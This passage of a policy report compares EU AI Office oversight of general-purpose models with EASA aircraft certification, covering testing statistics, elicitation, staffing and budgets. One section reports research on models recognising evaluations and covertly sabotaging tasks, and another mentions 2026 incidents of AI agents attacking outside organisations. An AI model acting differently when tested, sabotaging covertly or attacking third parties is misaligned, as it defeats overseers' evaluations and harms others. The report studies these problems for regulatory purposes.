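The overlap can also reduce supervision. According to a recital in the AI Act, a provider whose model is embedded in a designated platform or search engine is presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties if it follows the DSA's rules on risk management. The presumption ends if significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. A model's ability to help with cyberattacks is a likely example, since the DSA concerns risks from online services. OpenAI could still dispute which law covers a particular risk.

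### Does supervision after release come too late?

If a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, people can copy them within hours, and no order from the AI Office will retrieve every copy. Approval before release would be most valuable for such models, because it would give the regulator its only real chance to prevent the harm.

Most of the leading companies' best models run on the companies' own servers, so the companies can quickly restrict a feature or block access. In that respect, withdrawing a model is easier than grounding an airliner, although businesses that depend on the model could lose a service overnight. Supervision after release can also catch problems that nobody found in advance. EASA spends years on certification and still has to issue airworthiness directives for problems found afterwards.

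The Commission can order urgent interim measures that keep a model off the market, which is close to a power to block its release. But it could not use this power simply because nobody had tested the model properly yet, unless the lack of testing was itself a breach.

Outside testing of models before release is limited. The AI Office does not have to test a model before the public can use it. The Code calls for independent evaluators in many cases but makes exceptions, including for companies that cannot find qualified ones. Lawfare describes the pool of suitable evaluators as thin. The Office may therefore have to rely on a company's own tests before release, when harm would be easiest to prevent.

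Several duties under the AI Act apply before a model is released. The company has to notify the Commission once it knows that the model will reach the threshold. Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. In its guidelines for providers, the Commission treats a model's life as starting with its main training run. A company that has signed the Code must test the model during development and protect its weights from theft before anyone outside the company can use it.

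These duties are hard to reconcile with the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies this as a central question in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. Stanciuc cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

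The Commission's case looks stronger for a model that the company later sold in the EU, because the duty to assess risks from development would mean little if everything done during development were exempt. For a model that never leaves the company, the lawyers' reading is more convincing, because the Act's definition of general-purpose models excludes those used only for research and development before release. The AI Office may therefore have no clear power over models that companies can use internally for months, including to build their next models.

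An AI company needs no permit to test a new model with internet access, even if the model can attack other people's computers. A prototype airliner, by contrast, needs a permit to fly before its first test flight. Where the safety of the design is in question, EASA approves the conditions for that flight, and these can restrict where the aircraft flies and who may be on board.

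## What counts as evidence of safety

EASA's target is that each of the worst failures of an airliner's systems should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Neither the AI Act nor the Code of Practice sets a maximum failure rate for general-purpose models, and with current methods nobody could show that a model met one. A provider does have to assess its model seriously and explain its conclusion.

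### The one-in-a-billion target

Paragraph CS 25.1309 of EASA's specifications for large aeroplanes covers systems such as flight controls, hydraulics and electronics. It deals with "failure conditions", such as the loss of all control over the elevators, whatever combination of faults causes them. The worse the effect, the less likely the condition must be. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24* gives these classes and approximate limits:

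| Class | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | May exceed 10^-5 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10^-5 or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or death or serious injury of a few people | 10^-7 or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | 10^-9 or less |

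EASA derives the last figure from accident statistics. Serious accidents with operational or airframe-related causes used to happen about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about 10% of them. A new design should do no worse, so its systems should cause at most one serious accident per ten million hours, or 10^-7 per hour. EASA then assumes, "arbitrarily", that an aeroplane has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions, and gives each an equal share:

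10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

Suppose airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of one type for 3,000 hours a year over 30 years. For a failure condition that only just meets the target, the sum is:

1,000 × 3,000 × 30 = 9 × 10^7 flight hours

9 × 10^7 × 10^-9 = 0.09 expected events

The condition therefore has roughly a 9% chance of occurring during the fleet's life. If all hundred conditions were exactly at the limit, the fleet would suffer about nine catastrophic failures in 30 years, so a manufacturer needs to keep most of them well below the limit.

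If a manufacturer cannot practicably meet the target for a particular condition, EASA can accept well-proven design methods and a structured analysis instead, as long as the total probability of all catastrophic system failures stays at about 10^-7.

### Why testing cannot prove the target

If a failure occurs at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, a tester needs enough failure-free hours to bring that probability down to 5%:

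e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3/λ

For a rate of 10^-9 per hour, T is about 3 × 10^9 hours. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would need a thousand years to fly that many hours. Even if the fleet flew its whole 30-year life without the failure, the record would support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3.3 × 10^-8 per hour, which is 33 times the target.

The 900 flight hours in the A321XLR's certification would, by the same formula, rule out only failures more frequent than about one in 300 hours. But these flights are meant to check particular predictions about how the aircraft behaves. Engineers then use the confirmed predictions to analyse situations that nobody has flown. EASA generally prefers flight tests to show that an aircraft remains controllable after a failure in its flight controls. It may accept a simulation if the test would be too dangerous or the conditions too hard to reproduce.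 Flight data must support the simulation, and the closer the result comes to the limit, the better the simulation has to be.

### How a manufacturer makes the case

Most of the evidence comes from analyzing the design. In a fault tree analysis, for example, engineers start from a catastrophic event, work back to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and calculate each combination's probability from the failure rates of the parts.

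Redundancy makes very small probabilities possible. Suppose two separate channels can each move the elevators, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours. The manufacturer can realistically demonstrate that rate, since it takes about 300,000 failure-free hours on test benches or in service. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is:

10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10

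The result depends heavily on the two channels failing independently. If 1% of failures have a cause that affects both channels, such as a lightning strike or an error in shared software, both fail together at a rate of 10^-7 per hour, a hundred times the target. Hidden failures also raise the rate. If a broken backup goes unnoticed until an inspection every 1,000 hours, it is out of action about 0.5% of the time. The rate at which the main channel fails with no working backup is then 5 × 10^-8 per hour, fifty times the target.

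EASA does not rely on calculated probabilities alone. No single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely the manufacturer says it is, although a few failures fall under separate rules. Designers must eliminate dangerous hidden failures as far as practical. Where two failures would be enough to cause a catastrophe and one could stay hidden for more than one flight, the combined probability of such hidden failures may not exceed 1 in 1,000. In its guidance on flutter, a dangerous vibration of the structure, EASA also says it does not normally accept the loss of two hydraulic systems as extremely improbable, "regardless of probability calculations".

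Some risks cannot be usefully quantified. EASA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew or maintenance errors. If a warning is recognisable and the response does not overload the crew, analysts may assume that the pilots will respond correctly. Boeing made this kind of assumption about the 737 MAX, and it proved wrong in two fatal accidents.

Software is another exception because it does not wear out, so it has no failure rate in the way a pump does. An error in it causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions arise. Testing every possibility is feasible only for simple systems. A system with just 60 on/off inputs has about 10^18 combinations, and testing them all at a million a second would take more than 36,000 years.

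For complex systems, EASA accepts "development assurance", meaning evidence that the developer worked in a way likely to find and correct errors. The developer writes precise requirements, traces each one to the code that implements it, and checks that the tests have exercised the code thoroughly. The most demanding level, A, is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. This process does not produce a failure rate, so the one-in-a-billion figure does not strictly cover software errors. EASA accepts the process partly because software developed this way has a good record over decades of flying.

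### What the Code of Practice requires

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the Code's safety and security chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". The chapter's requirements mainly cover how a company assesses risk.

A signatory identifies the systemic risks of its model and writes scenarios for how each could cause harm. The four risks that need particular attention, such as offensive cyber operations, are the Commission's own examples of systemic risk, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The signatory then analyses each risk by evaluating the model and gathering information that does not depend on the model, such as research on past attacks. It must estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a wiki article. It may give the estimate in words, such as "unlikely" and "high impact",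 instead of calculating a probability.

To assess the risk that a small criminal gang uses a company's model to break into a hospital's network, evaluators might first give the model hacking tools and a simulated network to attack. They would then test whether the released version, with its safeguards, refuses to help. Finally, the company would have to estimate how many such gangs exist, how much the model adds to what they can already do, and how much damage they could cause. The tests contribute little to that last step, which depends mostly on expert judgement.

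Evaluators must also try hard to bring out what a model can do, a process called elicitation. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the chapter requires state-of-the-art methods that minimise both "under-elicitation" and deception by the model. The effort should match what a potential attacker could manage, and can include better prompts, extra tools, more computing time or further training. At least one developer has published results from biological and chemical evaluations that allow the model five attempts.

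The number of attempts makes a large difference. If a model succeeds in 10% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in five is:

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

A company that reported only the first figure could make its model look much less capable than it would be when used by a patient attacker.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) often requires companies to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. An aircraft manufacturer normally works to the specifications in force when it applied for certification, whereas the standard for AI evidence rises as methods improve. A rising standard suits a young field, but companies cannot know for certain which tests the AI Office will consider adequate. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who led the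 Code's drafting asked the Office to keep adding guidance as the field develops.

The Code also lets a company skip an outside evaluation if it shows, partly through benchmark results, that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. EASA compares new designs with established ones too, but engineers usually understand why a new fuel tank behaves like an old one. Two AI models with the same benchmark scores can still respond very differently to an unusual prompt.

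### What 10,000 successful tests prove

The formula for failure-free flight hours also works for AI tests. If a model completes 10,000 independent runs without a dangerous answer, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below:

3 ÷ 10,000 = 3 × 10^-4

This is a weak guarantee for a popular product. If users send a million comparable requests a day, it allows up to 300 dangerous answers a day.

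One advantage AI developers have over aircraft manufacturers is that they can run many copies of a model at once. Supporting a limit of 10^-9 would take 3 × 10^9 runs without a failure. At one US cent per run, that would cost $30 million, which the largest companies could afford, so the number of tests is not the main obstacle.

A test result applies only to requests like those in the test. Testing a model on 10,000 English questions from ordinary users reveals little about how it will answer questions in Hungarian, or how it will behave as an agent working alone for two days with access to a company's email. A hundred prompts repeated a hundred times each also provide much less information than 10,000 different prompts. Each new release has to be tested again, because retraining can change behaviour unintentionally.

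Attackers make the statistics even less useful. A person who wants help with a cyberattack can try hundreds of phrasings and publish the one that works, whereas lightning strikes an aircraft without targeting its weakest part. The model's average failure rate on a random sample of requests then hardly matters. The time and skill needed to find a weakness are more relevant, and testers can measure them for a particular team and budget, but not for every future attacker.

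No person can read three billion answers, so the company would also have to use another AI model to score them. If that model consistently misses one kind of dangerous answer, more runs will not reveal it.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluators also need the model to behave in a test as it would in real use, so it matters whether the model can tell the two apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave leading models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, while the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both models and people did better when the transcripts showed an AI agent carrying out a task.

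Recognising a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour, but *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, provides stronger evidence that it can. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, for example by secretly sabotaging a task. Across their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it was probably in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

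These results weaken the statistical argument, because if a model behaves better when it detects a test, its clean runs come from different conditions than its real use. However, the results come from deliberately artificial tests of models from 2025, and they do not show that every good safety result is misleading.

Aircraft engineers rarely have to worry that a part will behave differently when tested, since a wing bends the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. The closest parallel is probably Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Engineers wrote that code on purpose and investigators could find it, whereas a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

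More realistic tests are one way to make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested, but they can be dangerous if they give an agent real tools and internet access. The 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents attacked outside organisations show how much harm such an agent can do. Evaluators can also examine the model's internal state for signs that it has recognised a test. This makes the Commission's power to demand access to a model's internals valuable, although the methods for interpreting what evaluators find are still immature.

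### Machine learning inside aircraft

EASA faces some of the same problems when a manufacturer wants to use machine learning in an aircraft. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains why ordinary development assurance does not work well for machine learning. They work for the aerospace companies Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, so they see the problem from the applicant's side.

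In conventional software, an engineer can trace a requirement to particular lines of code. A neural network's behaviour comes from training data and a large set of numerical weights, and nobody can point to the weights that implement a particular requirement. Code coverage also becomes almost meaningless. It normally shows which parts of a program no test has run, but every input to a neural network uses all its neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

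EASA's answer is "learning assurance". The developer must show, with enough confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the trained component performs as specified, and that it copes with new inputs. For a camera system that detects runways, the work might go as follows:

1. The developer defines the operating conditions, such as daylight, a minimum visibility, certain types of runway and a range of approach angles.
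2. It collects images that represent those conditions, checks their labels and keeps some of them out of training.
3. It trains the network on the ground and then freezes it, so that the network does not keep learning in flight.
4. It tests the frozen network on the reserved images and estimates how much worse it might perform on images it has never seen.
5. It transfers the network to the aircraft's computer and shows that the transfer has not degraded it.
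6. After approval, the system records data so that the company can monitor its performance and investigators can examine an accident.

The other steps depend on the first, which defines the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes this set of conditions, the "operational design domain", as a key part of the developer's argument. The domain determines which data the developer needs. If it excludes snow, the developer doesn't need images of snowy runways, but the pilots must know not to rely on the system in snow.

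Even then, the network would not normally have to achieve 10^-9 alone. To support an error rate of 1 in 10,000 landings, the developer would need about 30,000 independent test landings without an error, which is demanding but possible. A separate conventional system could catch the remaining errors, as long as fog or glare does not make both fail at once.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA would initially exclude machine learning components at the two most demanding assurance levels, A and B, and accept only supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) that is completed before the system enters service. EASA also holds a neural network to the full requirements of its assigned level, even when the network is part of a larger system.

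### EASA's proposed rules

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, for public comment on 10 November 2025. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The draft covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, it covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves generative AI for later.

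The rules are still some way from being binding. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for the project list the rules that EASA may amend, including those for aircrew, air traffic control, aerodromes and drone traffic.

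EASA has meanwhile used special conditions to apply its technical guidance to individual projects. It groups uses of AI into levels according to the human role, as it explained in a September paper for a conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur (EASA, 2026). At level 1, AI assists a person. At level 2, it takes some decisions or actions under human oversight. At level 3, it may operate with little or no human intervention. EASA (2026) released its newest guidance, covering level 3, for comment in June, together with guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

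The AI applications nearest to approval might be systems that warn pilots of a possible runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft, according to Dubois in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*. An overrun warning is a modest, sensible start because conventional software can already do the job and the pilots remain in control. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

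The US Federal Aviation Administration has also started with a low-risk function. It worked with Collins Aerospace on a neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. Pilots can ignore the advice, so the function has one of the lowest assurance levels, D. The agency and Collins agreed on what evidence would show compliance, without waiting for general rules on machine learning.

Some pilots doubt that more evidence will be enough. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable for these applications. EASA requires explanations that suit the user and the risk, but it does not require engineers to understand every step inside a network. It expects additional safeguards where they cannot.

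### How the 2026 amendments treat aviation

EASA still certifies aircraft that use AI, but the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. These requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

In July 2026 the European Union added this duty to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation, on matters such as aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers, with effect from 27 July. Legislators called the change a "technical correction". The wording "take into account" lets the Commission adapt the requirements, so a manufacturer should not have to prove the same point under two systems.

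This division of work seems sensible. An AI specialist could examine the runway detector's training data, but EASA knows what happens if the detector fails 60 metres above the ground. The AI Office would have to learn aviation before it could judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

### Would EASA's expertise transfer to general-purpose models?

Some of EASA's habits of reasoning would help the AI Office, though its knowledge of aircraft would be of little use. One such habit is doubting claims that safeguards are independent. Suppose a model complies with 1% of dangerous requests, and a separate filter misses 1% of dangerous answers. If the two fail independently, only 1 dangerous request in 10,000 gets a dangerous answer. But a request disguised as fiction might fool both, so the real figure could be close to 1 in 100. EASA's engineers routinely look for shared causes of failure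 like this, and an AI company's safety case deserves the same scrutiny.

The AI Office could also adopt EASA's practices of agreeing on tests before seeing the results and tying evidence to one exact version of a product. Neither requires a certification system for AI. For example, a provider could state before a major evaluation which results would make it delay the release.

Learning assurance transfers much less well, because it depends on defined operating conditions. EASA suggests that aviation authorities begin by establishing what task a system will support, where its limits lie and what people should not use it for. A company that sells a general-purpose model cannot usefully say what task it will support. The same model may write poetry, diagnose a network fault and control a web browser, and customers will find uses that the company never considered. Without a defined domain, nobody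 can check whether the test data are representative.

The Code's risk scenarios are a partial substitute. They define ways a model could cause harm, and evaluators can test each one, as in the example of the criminal gang. But good results in every scenario show only that the model passed in the situations someone thought of. EASA also struggles with unforeseen failures, though decades of accident reports have made its list of scenarios much more complete.

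EASA's caution is perhaps the strongest evidence against simply transferring its approach to the AI Office. Its initial policy kept even narrow, frozen neural networks out of the most critical functions, although it knows aviation's operating conditions well. At the AI Office, EASA's specialists could improve the arguments that companies submit, but they could not certify a general-purpose model to the standard of an airliner because the necessary methods do not exist.

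Safety is easier to show for a product with a narrow purpose. Suppose a supplier uses a general-purpose model to build a cockpit assistant that helps pilots find the right emergency checklist. The AI Office would supervise the provider of the underlying model, while EASA would judge the assistant in the aircraft. The supplier could restrict the assistant to approved checklists, test it on realistic emergencies and keep one version of the model in service. If the model's provider released an update, EASA's approach would require the supplier to work out which of its evidence was still valid before installing the update.

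## Staff, money and scientific advice

Both regulators rely on evidence that companies produce, so they need specialists who can tell when a company's argument is wrong. EASA's 2026 budget provides for 830 staff. The AI Office has a little over 140, about 70 of whom work in the two units that enforce the AI Act. The Office also has a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, who can advise and warn it but cannot take decisions. Turning the Office into an agency would make it easier to offer specialists permanent jobs, but would not by itself raise their salaries or increase the number of people in Europe who know how to evaluate an AI model.

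### EASA's staff and budget

EASA's *Statement of revenue and expenditure for the 2026 financial year* (2026) lists 700 temporary posts, 106 contract staff and 24 experts on loan from national administrations, for a total of 830. "Temporary" is a category in EU staff law, and people in these posts can stay at an agency for most of their careers. The figures are authorised posts and estimates, so the number of people at work is probably somewhat lower.

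Of the 700 posts, 599 are for administrators, the group that includes engineers, lawyers and other graduates. About two-thirds of these (396) are in grades AD 8 to AD 11, which people usually reach only after years of professional experience. The budget does not show how many administrators certify designs. EASA also deals with pilots, airlines, aerodromes and drones, and it needs accountants and IT staff. The 2026 plan has 16 more administrator posts than the 2025 plan, all in the two lowest grades, which suggests that EASA is bringing in younger people to train.

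EASA expects its money for 2026 to come from these sources:

| Source | € million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fees and charges | 171.3 | 66% |
| EU subsidy | 45.2 | 17% |
| Budgetary corrections | 37.6 | 15% |
| Contributions from non-EU countries | 3.1 | 1% |
| Administrative operations | 1.9 | 1% |
| Total | 259.1 | 100% |

The "budgetary corrections" appear to be mostly unspent fee income from earlier years, which EASA keeps in reserve. Excluding them, fees make up about 77% of the year's income. Staff are the largest expense, at €137.0 million. EASA also budgets €26.3 million for certification activities and €8.1 million for travel, because its specialists have to visit factories and attend tests.

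Fees can support a larger staff only if they cover EASA's costs. In *CAAR 2024*, EASA's annual activity report, the chair of the management board acknowledged that the agency's finances were not yet sustainable. The board had set up a study group, which recommended changing the fees so that revenue covers all costs. The group also recommended seeking money from airspace users to pay for EASA's work on air traffic management, according to *EASA feedback on Fees and Charges 2026* by ERA, an association of European regional airlines. Flottau, in *EASA Proposes Higher Fees Starting In 2026*, described the proposed rise in existing fees as significant. Expected fee income in the 2026 budget is 22% higher than in the 2025 budget. EASA cannot raise the fees itself, because the Commission adopts the rates.

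### Where EASA's specialists came from

EASA could draw on existing expertise when it began work in 2003, because it took over certification from national authorities that had been doing it for decades. It had few specialists of its own, so it paid those authorities to carry out much of the technical work. As it grew, it recruited people from them and from manufacturers.

EASA still outsources some certification and oversight work to national aviation authorities and to "qualified entities", which are outside bodies it can entrust with such tasks. In June 2026, its management board moved money from the accumulated fee surplus to pay for more of this outsourcing (EASA, 2026).

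The aviation industry also trains people who can later work for EASA. Engineers who check compliance at design organisations learn certification from the company's side. At EASA, a newcomer can follow an airliner project from application to approval alongside colleagues who have already completed several.

The AI Office could not recruit in the same way in 2024. No national authority in the EU had decades of experience supervising general-purpose models, and few developers had staff who checked compliance with rules on systemic risk, because hardly any such rules existed. Most people who evaluate advanced models learned to do so in the past few years, at AI companies or small research organisations. An agency founded in 2024 would have faced the same shortage.

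### How many people work at the AI Office

The AI Office took about two years to reach its original staffing target. The Commission announced in May 2024 that the Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). By December 2024 it had only about 85, as Voss complained. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the number at more than 125 around September 2025 and reported plans to hire 35 more by the end of the year.

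That would have made about 160 staff. But in 2026, before the enforcement powers began, Commissioner Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández for Agence Europe. The European Commission's website gave a figure of more than 125 in May 2026, but this was probably out of date because it was the same as the previous autumn's.

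Virkkunen said that more than 40 of these people worked in the AI Safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a lower figure on 28 July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a *New York Times* article from late September that put the number at about 40. Departures or different ways of counting people on loan or about to start could explain the difference.

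Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit had 71 people between them just before 2 August. The compliance unit therefore had roughly 30 to 35 of them.

Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Virkkunen. In a vacancy notice, the European Commission (2025) listed the unit's work as developing test protocols, assessing models' capabilities and risks, dealing with providers on compliance and representing the EU in international AI safety initiatives. With staff spread across these tasks, probably well under 40 could examine a model on any given day.

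*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported on 31 July that the AI Office was expanding by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. In a call for applicants that month, the European Commission (2026) estimated that about 40 contract jobs would become available during 2027, mainly in the safety and compliance units. These are probably the same posts, in which case few of the 38 had started when enforcement began.

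MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan for 53 additional staff, who would help centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can try out AI systems under supervision. The 53 may overlap with the other two figures, so adding all three could overstate the total.

### Why the AI Office finds it hard to hire

Pay is the most obvious difficulty. Transformer found job advertisements from the Office offering $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, pointed out that these would be good salaries in almost any other field. But technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year, and the EU's fixed pay scales make it hard for the Office to compete.

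The Office has still attracted some good people. Jan Brauner, the safety unit's first member, came from Oxford University and the research organisation RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government. The Office also recruited 27 technology specialists through two rounds of applications in 2024. Some people evidently accept lower pay for public work, but at least two of the Office's staff moved to the AI Security Institute in 2025.

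Recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must also be EU citizens, which excludes most of the world's specialists, including people trained in Britain who do not have an EU passport. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small. Many of these specialists move to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London, Paris and Amsterdam to Brussels.

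There is also pressure to balance the number of staff from each member state. András Baneth, a consultant on EU careers, thought this was an unspoken political wish rather than a fixed rule. However, a July 2026 vacancy notice for a legal officer (European Commission, 2026) refers to a list of underrepresented member states, so the Commission formally tracks nationality in at least some of its recruitment.

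The type of contract has received less attention than pay. The AI Office's jobs for 2027 are for contract agents, who will work as technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. Contract agents at the Commission's headquarters can normally stay for at most six years. EASA employs most of its specialists in temporary posts, which can become permanent. It has only 36 contract staff in the group from which the AI Office is recruiting its technology specialists.

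A technology specialist who joins the AI Office in 2027 on such a contract would have to leave by 2033 or find another kind of post. At EASA, someone could spend the same six years certifying a single airliner and then use that experience on the next one. Long experience is worth somewhat less in AI, which changes faster than aircraft, but skills such as questioning a company's evidence or recognising a badly designed test stay useful for longer.

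### Two posts that stayed empty

The AI Office also went without key leaders for a long time. Its AI Safety unit had no head from the Office's opening in June 2024 until December 2025, when Matthieu Delescluse took the post (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). He brought two decades of experience in digital policy.

The search for a lead scientific adviser took even longer. Applications closed in December 2024, and Euronews (2025) reported the following May that the post was still open, although dozens of people had applied. The adviser leads the Office's scientific approach to general-purpose models, focusing on testing and evaluating them with the safety unit.

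Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, objected to choosing the adviser from the Commission's existing staff. They expected the adviser to strongly influence hiring, and argued that good scientists would be reluctant to join an office without a respected scientist in charge. They also doubted that any Commission official had the necessary credentials.

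The Commission eventually chose an outsider, the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate, as the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. Abate's field includes formal verification, the use of mathematics to prove that a system behaves as specified. Politis reported the appointment just before enforcement began, more than a year and a half after applications closed. Abate will support the assessment of general-purpose models and the Office's work on innovation, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*.

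These vacancies mattered because the Office was preparing its methods at the time. Providers' duties began in August 2025, when the Office had neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser. Staff below those posts could still do technical work, but there was no one in a senior scientific post to decide which tests to prioritise or to defend those choices to the companies.

### Help from elsewhere in the Commission

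The AI Office can draw on some expertise from outside its own staff. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, runs the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which helps enforce the Digital Services Act and studies how large platforms' algorithms behave. The EU Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) also supports DG CONNECT. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos, the model whose hacking abilities prompted the parliamentary question about the Office's staff.

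The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it can ask colleagues at the Joint Research Centre for help without a formal agreement. This advantage is limited, because an agency could sign an agreement with the Centre, and the colleagues there have other work to do. Their expertise in recommendation algorithms is also only partly useful for judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

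The Commission also pays contractors to help develop evaluations of systemic risks. Contractors can start sooner than new officials and may have skills that the Office lacks, but the Office still needs people who can specify the work and recognise when it is poor. Many qualified evaluators also work for AI companies, which can create a conflict of interest. EASA has less of this problem when it outsources because much of the work goes to national authorities, which do not depend on manufacturers for contracts.

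### How many staff would be enough?

Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for stronger enforcement of the AI Act, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Lawfare reports this figure and Pour Demain's view that the planned staff and budget look inadequate. It does not give the calculation behind the figure, so 160 is best treated as a rough indication. Voss wanted more than 200 people working on the Act as early as 2025.

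If all 71 people in the two enforcement units counted towards Pour Demain's target, the Office would need 89 more. The jobs planned for 2027 would provide about 40, as long as nobody left. But the compliance unit also works on other parts of the AI Act, such as guidance on high-risk systems, so the real gap is larger.

The salaries would not be a great expense for the EU. EASA spends about €165,000 a year per person on staff, including recruitment and medical services:

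€137.0 million ÷ 830 ≈ €165,000

160 × €165,000 ≈ €26 million a year

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimates the AI Office's total funding at €46.5 million, according to Transformer. That figure is not directly comparable with EASA's annual budget, because the Commission provides the Office's buildings, personnel services and much of its legal support.

The number of staff per company is also hard to compare. The Commission sent its first formal questions to more than 30 AI companies, so the two enforcement units have about two people per company. This average is misleading because the work varies widely. Checking whether a small provider has published a summary of its training data might take an afternoon, while assessing a leading model for several systemic risks could occupy a team for months. Dividing EASA's staff by the number of manufacturers would also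 be misleading, since many of its staff do not certify designs and approved manufacturers do much of the checking themselves.

### The scientific panel

The scientific panel is the AI Office's largest source of outside expertise. Article 68 of the AI Act requires it, and Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454 sets out how it works, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The panel advises the AI Office and national authorities on systemic risks, evaluation methods and model classification, and can help national authorities supervise systems if they ask.

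The Commission decides the size of the panel for each two-year term after consulting the AI Board. In its call for applicants, the European Commission (2025) set the number at 60, the maximum. Before the panel had any members, Zenner (2025) described it in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* as one of Europe's most influential bodies in digital governance. Applications were open from 16 June to 14 September 2025, and the Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026, ten months after providers' duties began.

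Candidates needed up-to-date knowledge in areas such as model evaluation, risk assessment or technical safeguards. At least 80% of members must come from the EU or associated countries of the European Free Trade Association and the European Economic Area, such as Norway, and no country may have more than three members. If two candidates were equally qualified, the Commission preferred the one from the underrepresented gender.

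The European Commission's published list of panel members includes at least one from each of the 27 member states. Ten of the 60 members come from countries outside the European group, including Canada, the United States and China. One of them is Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. The panel can draw on people the AI Office could not normally hire because of their nationality. Members also keep their ordinary jobs, so the Office's pay scales matter less in recruiting them.

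### Conflicts of interest

Panel members must be independent of AI providers, and they may not seek or take instructions from anyone in this work. They therefore have stronger formal protection from political pressure than the AI Office's staff. Each member publishes a declaration of interests and signs a promise of confidentiality, and the AI Office must have procedures for managing conflicts of interest.

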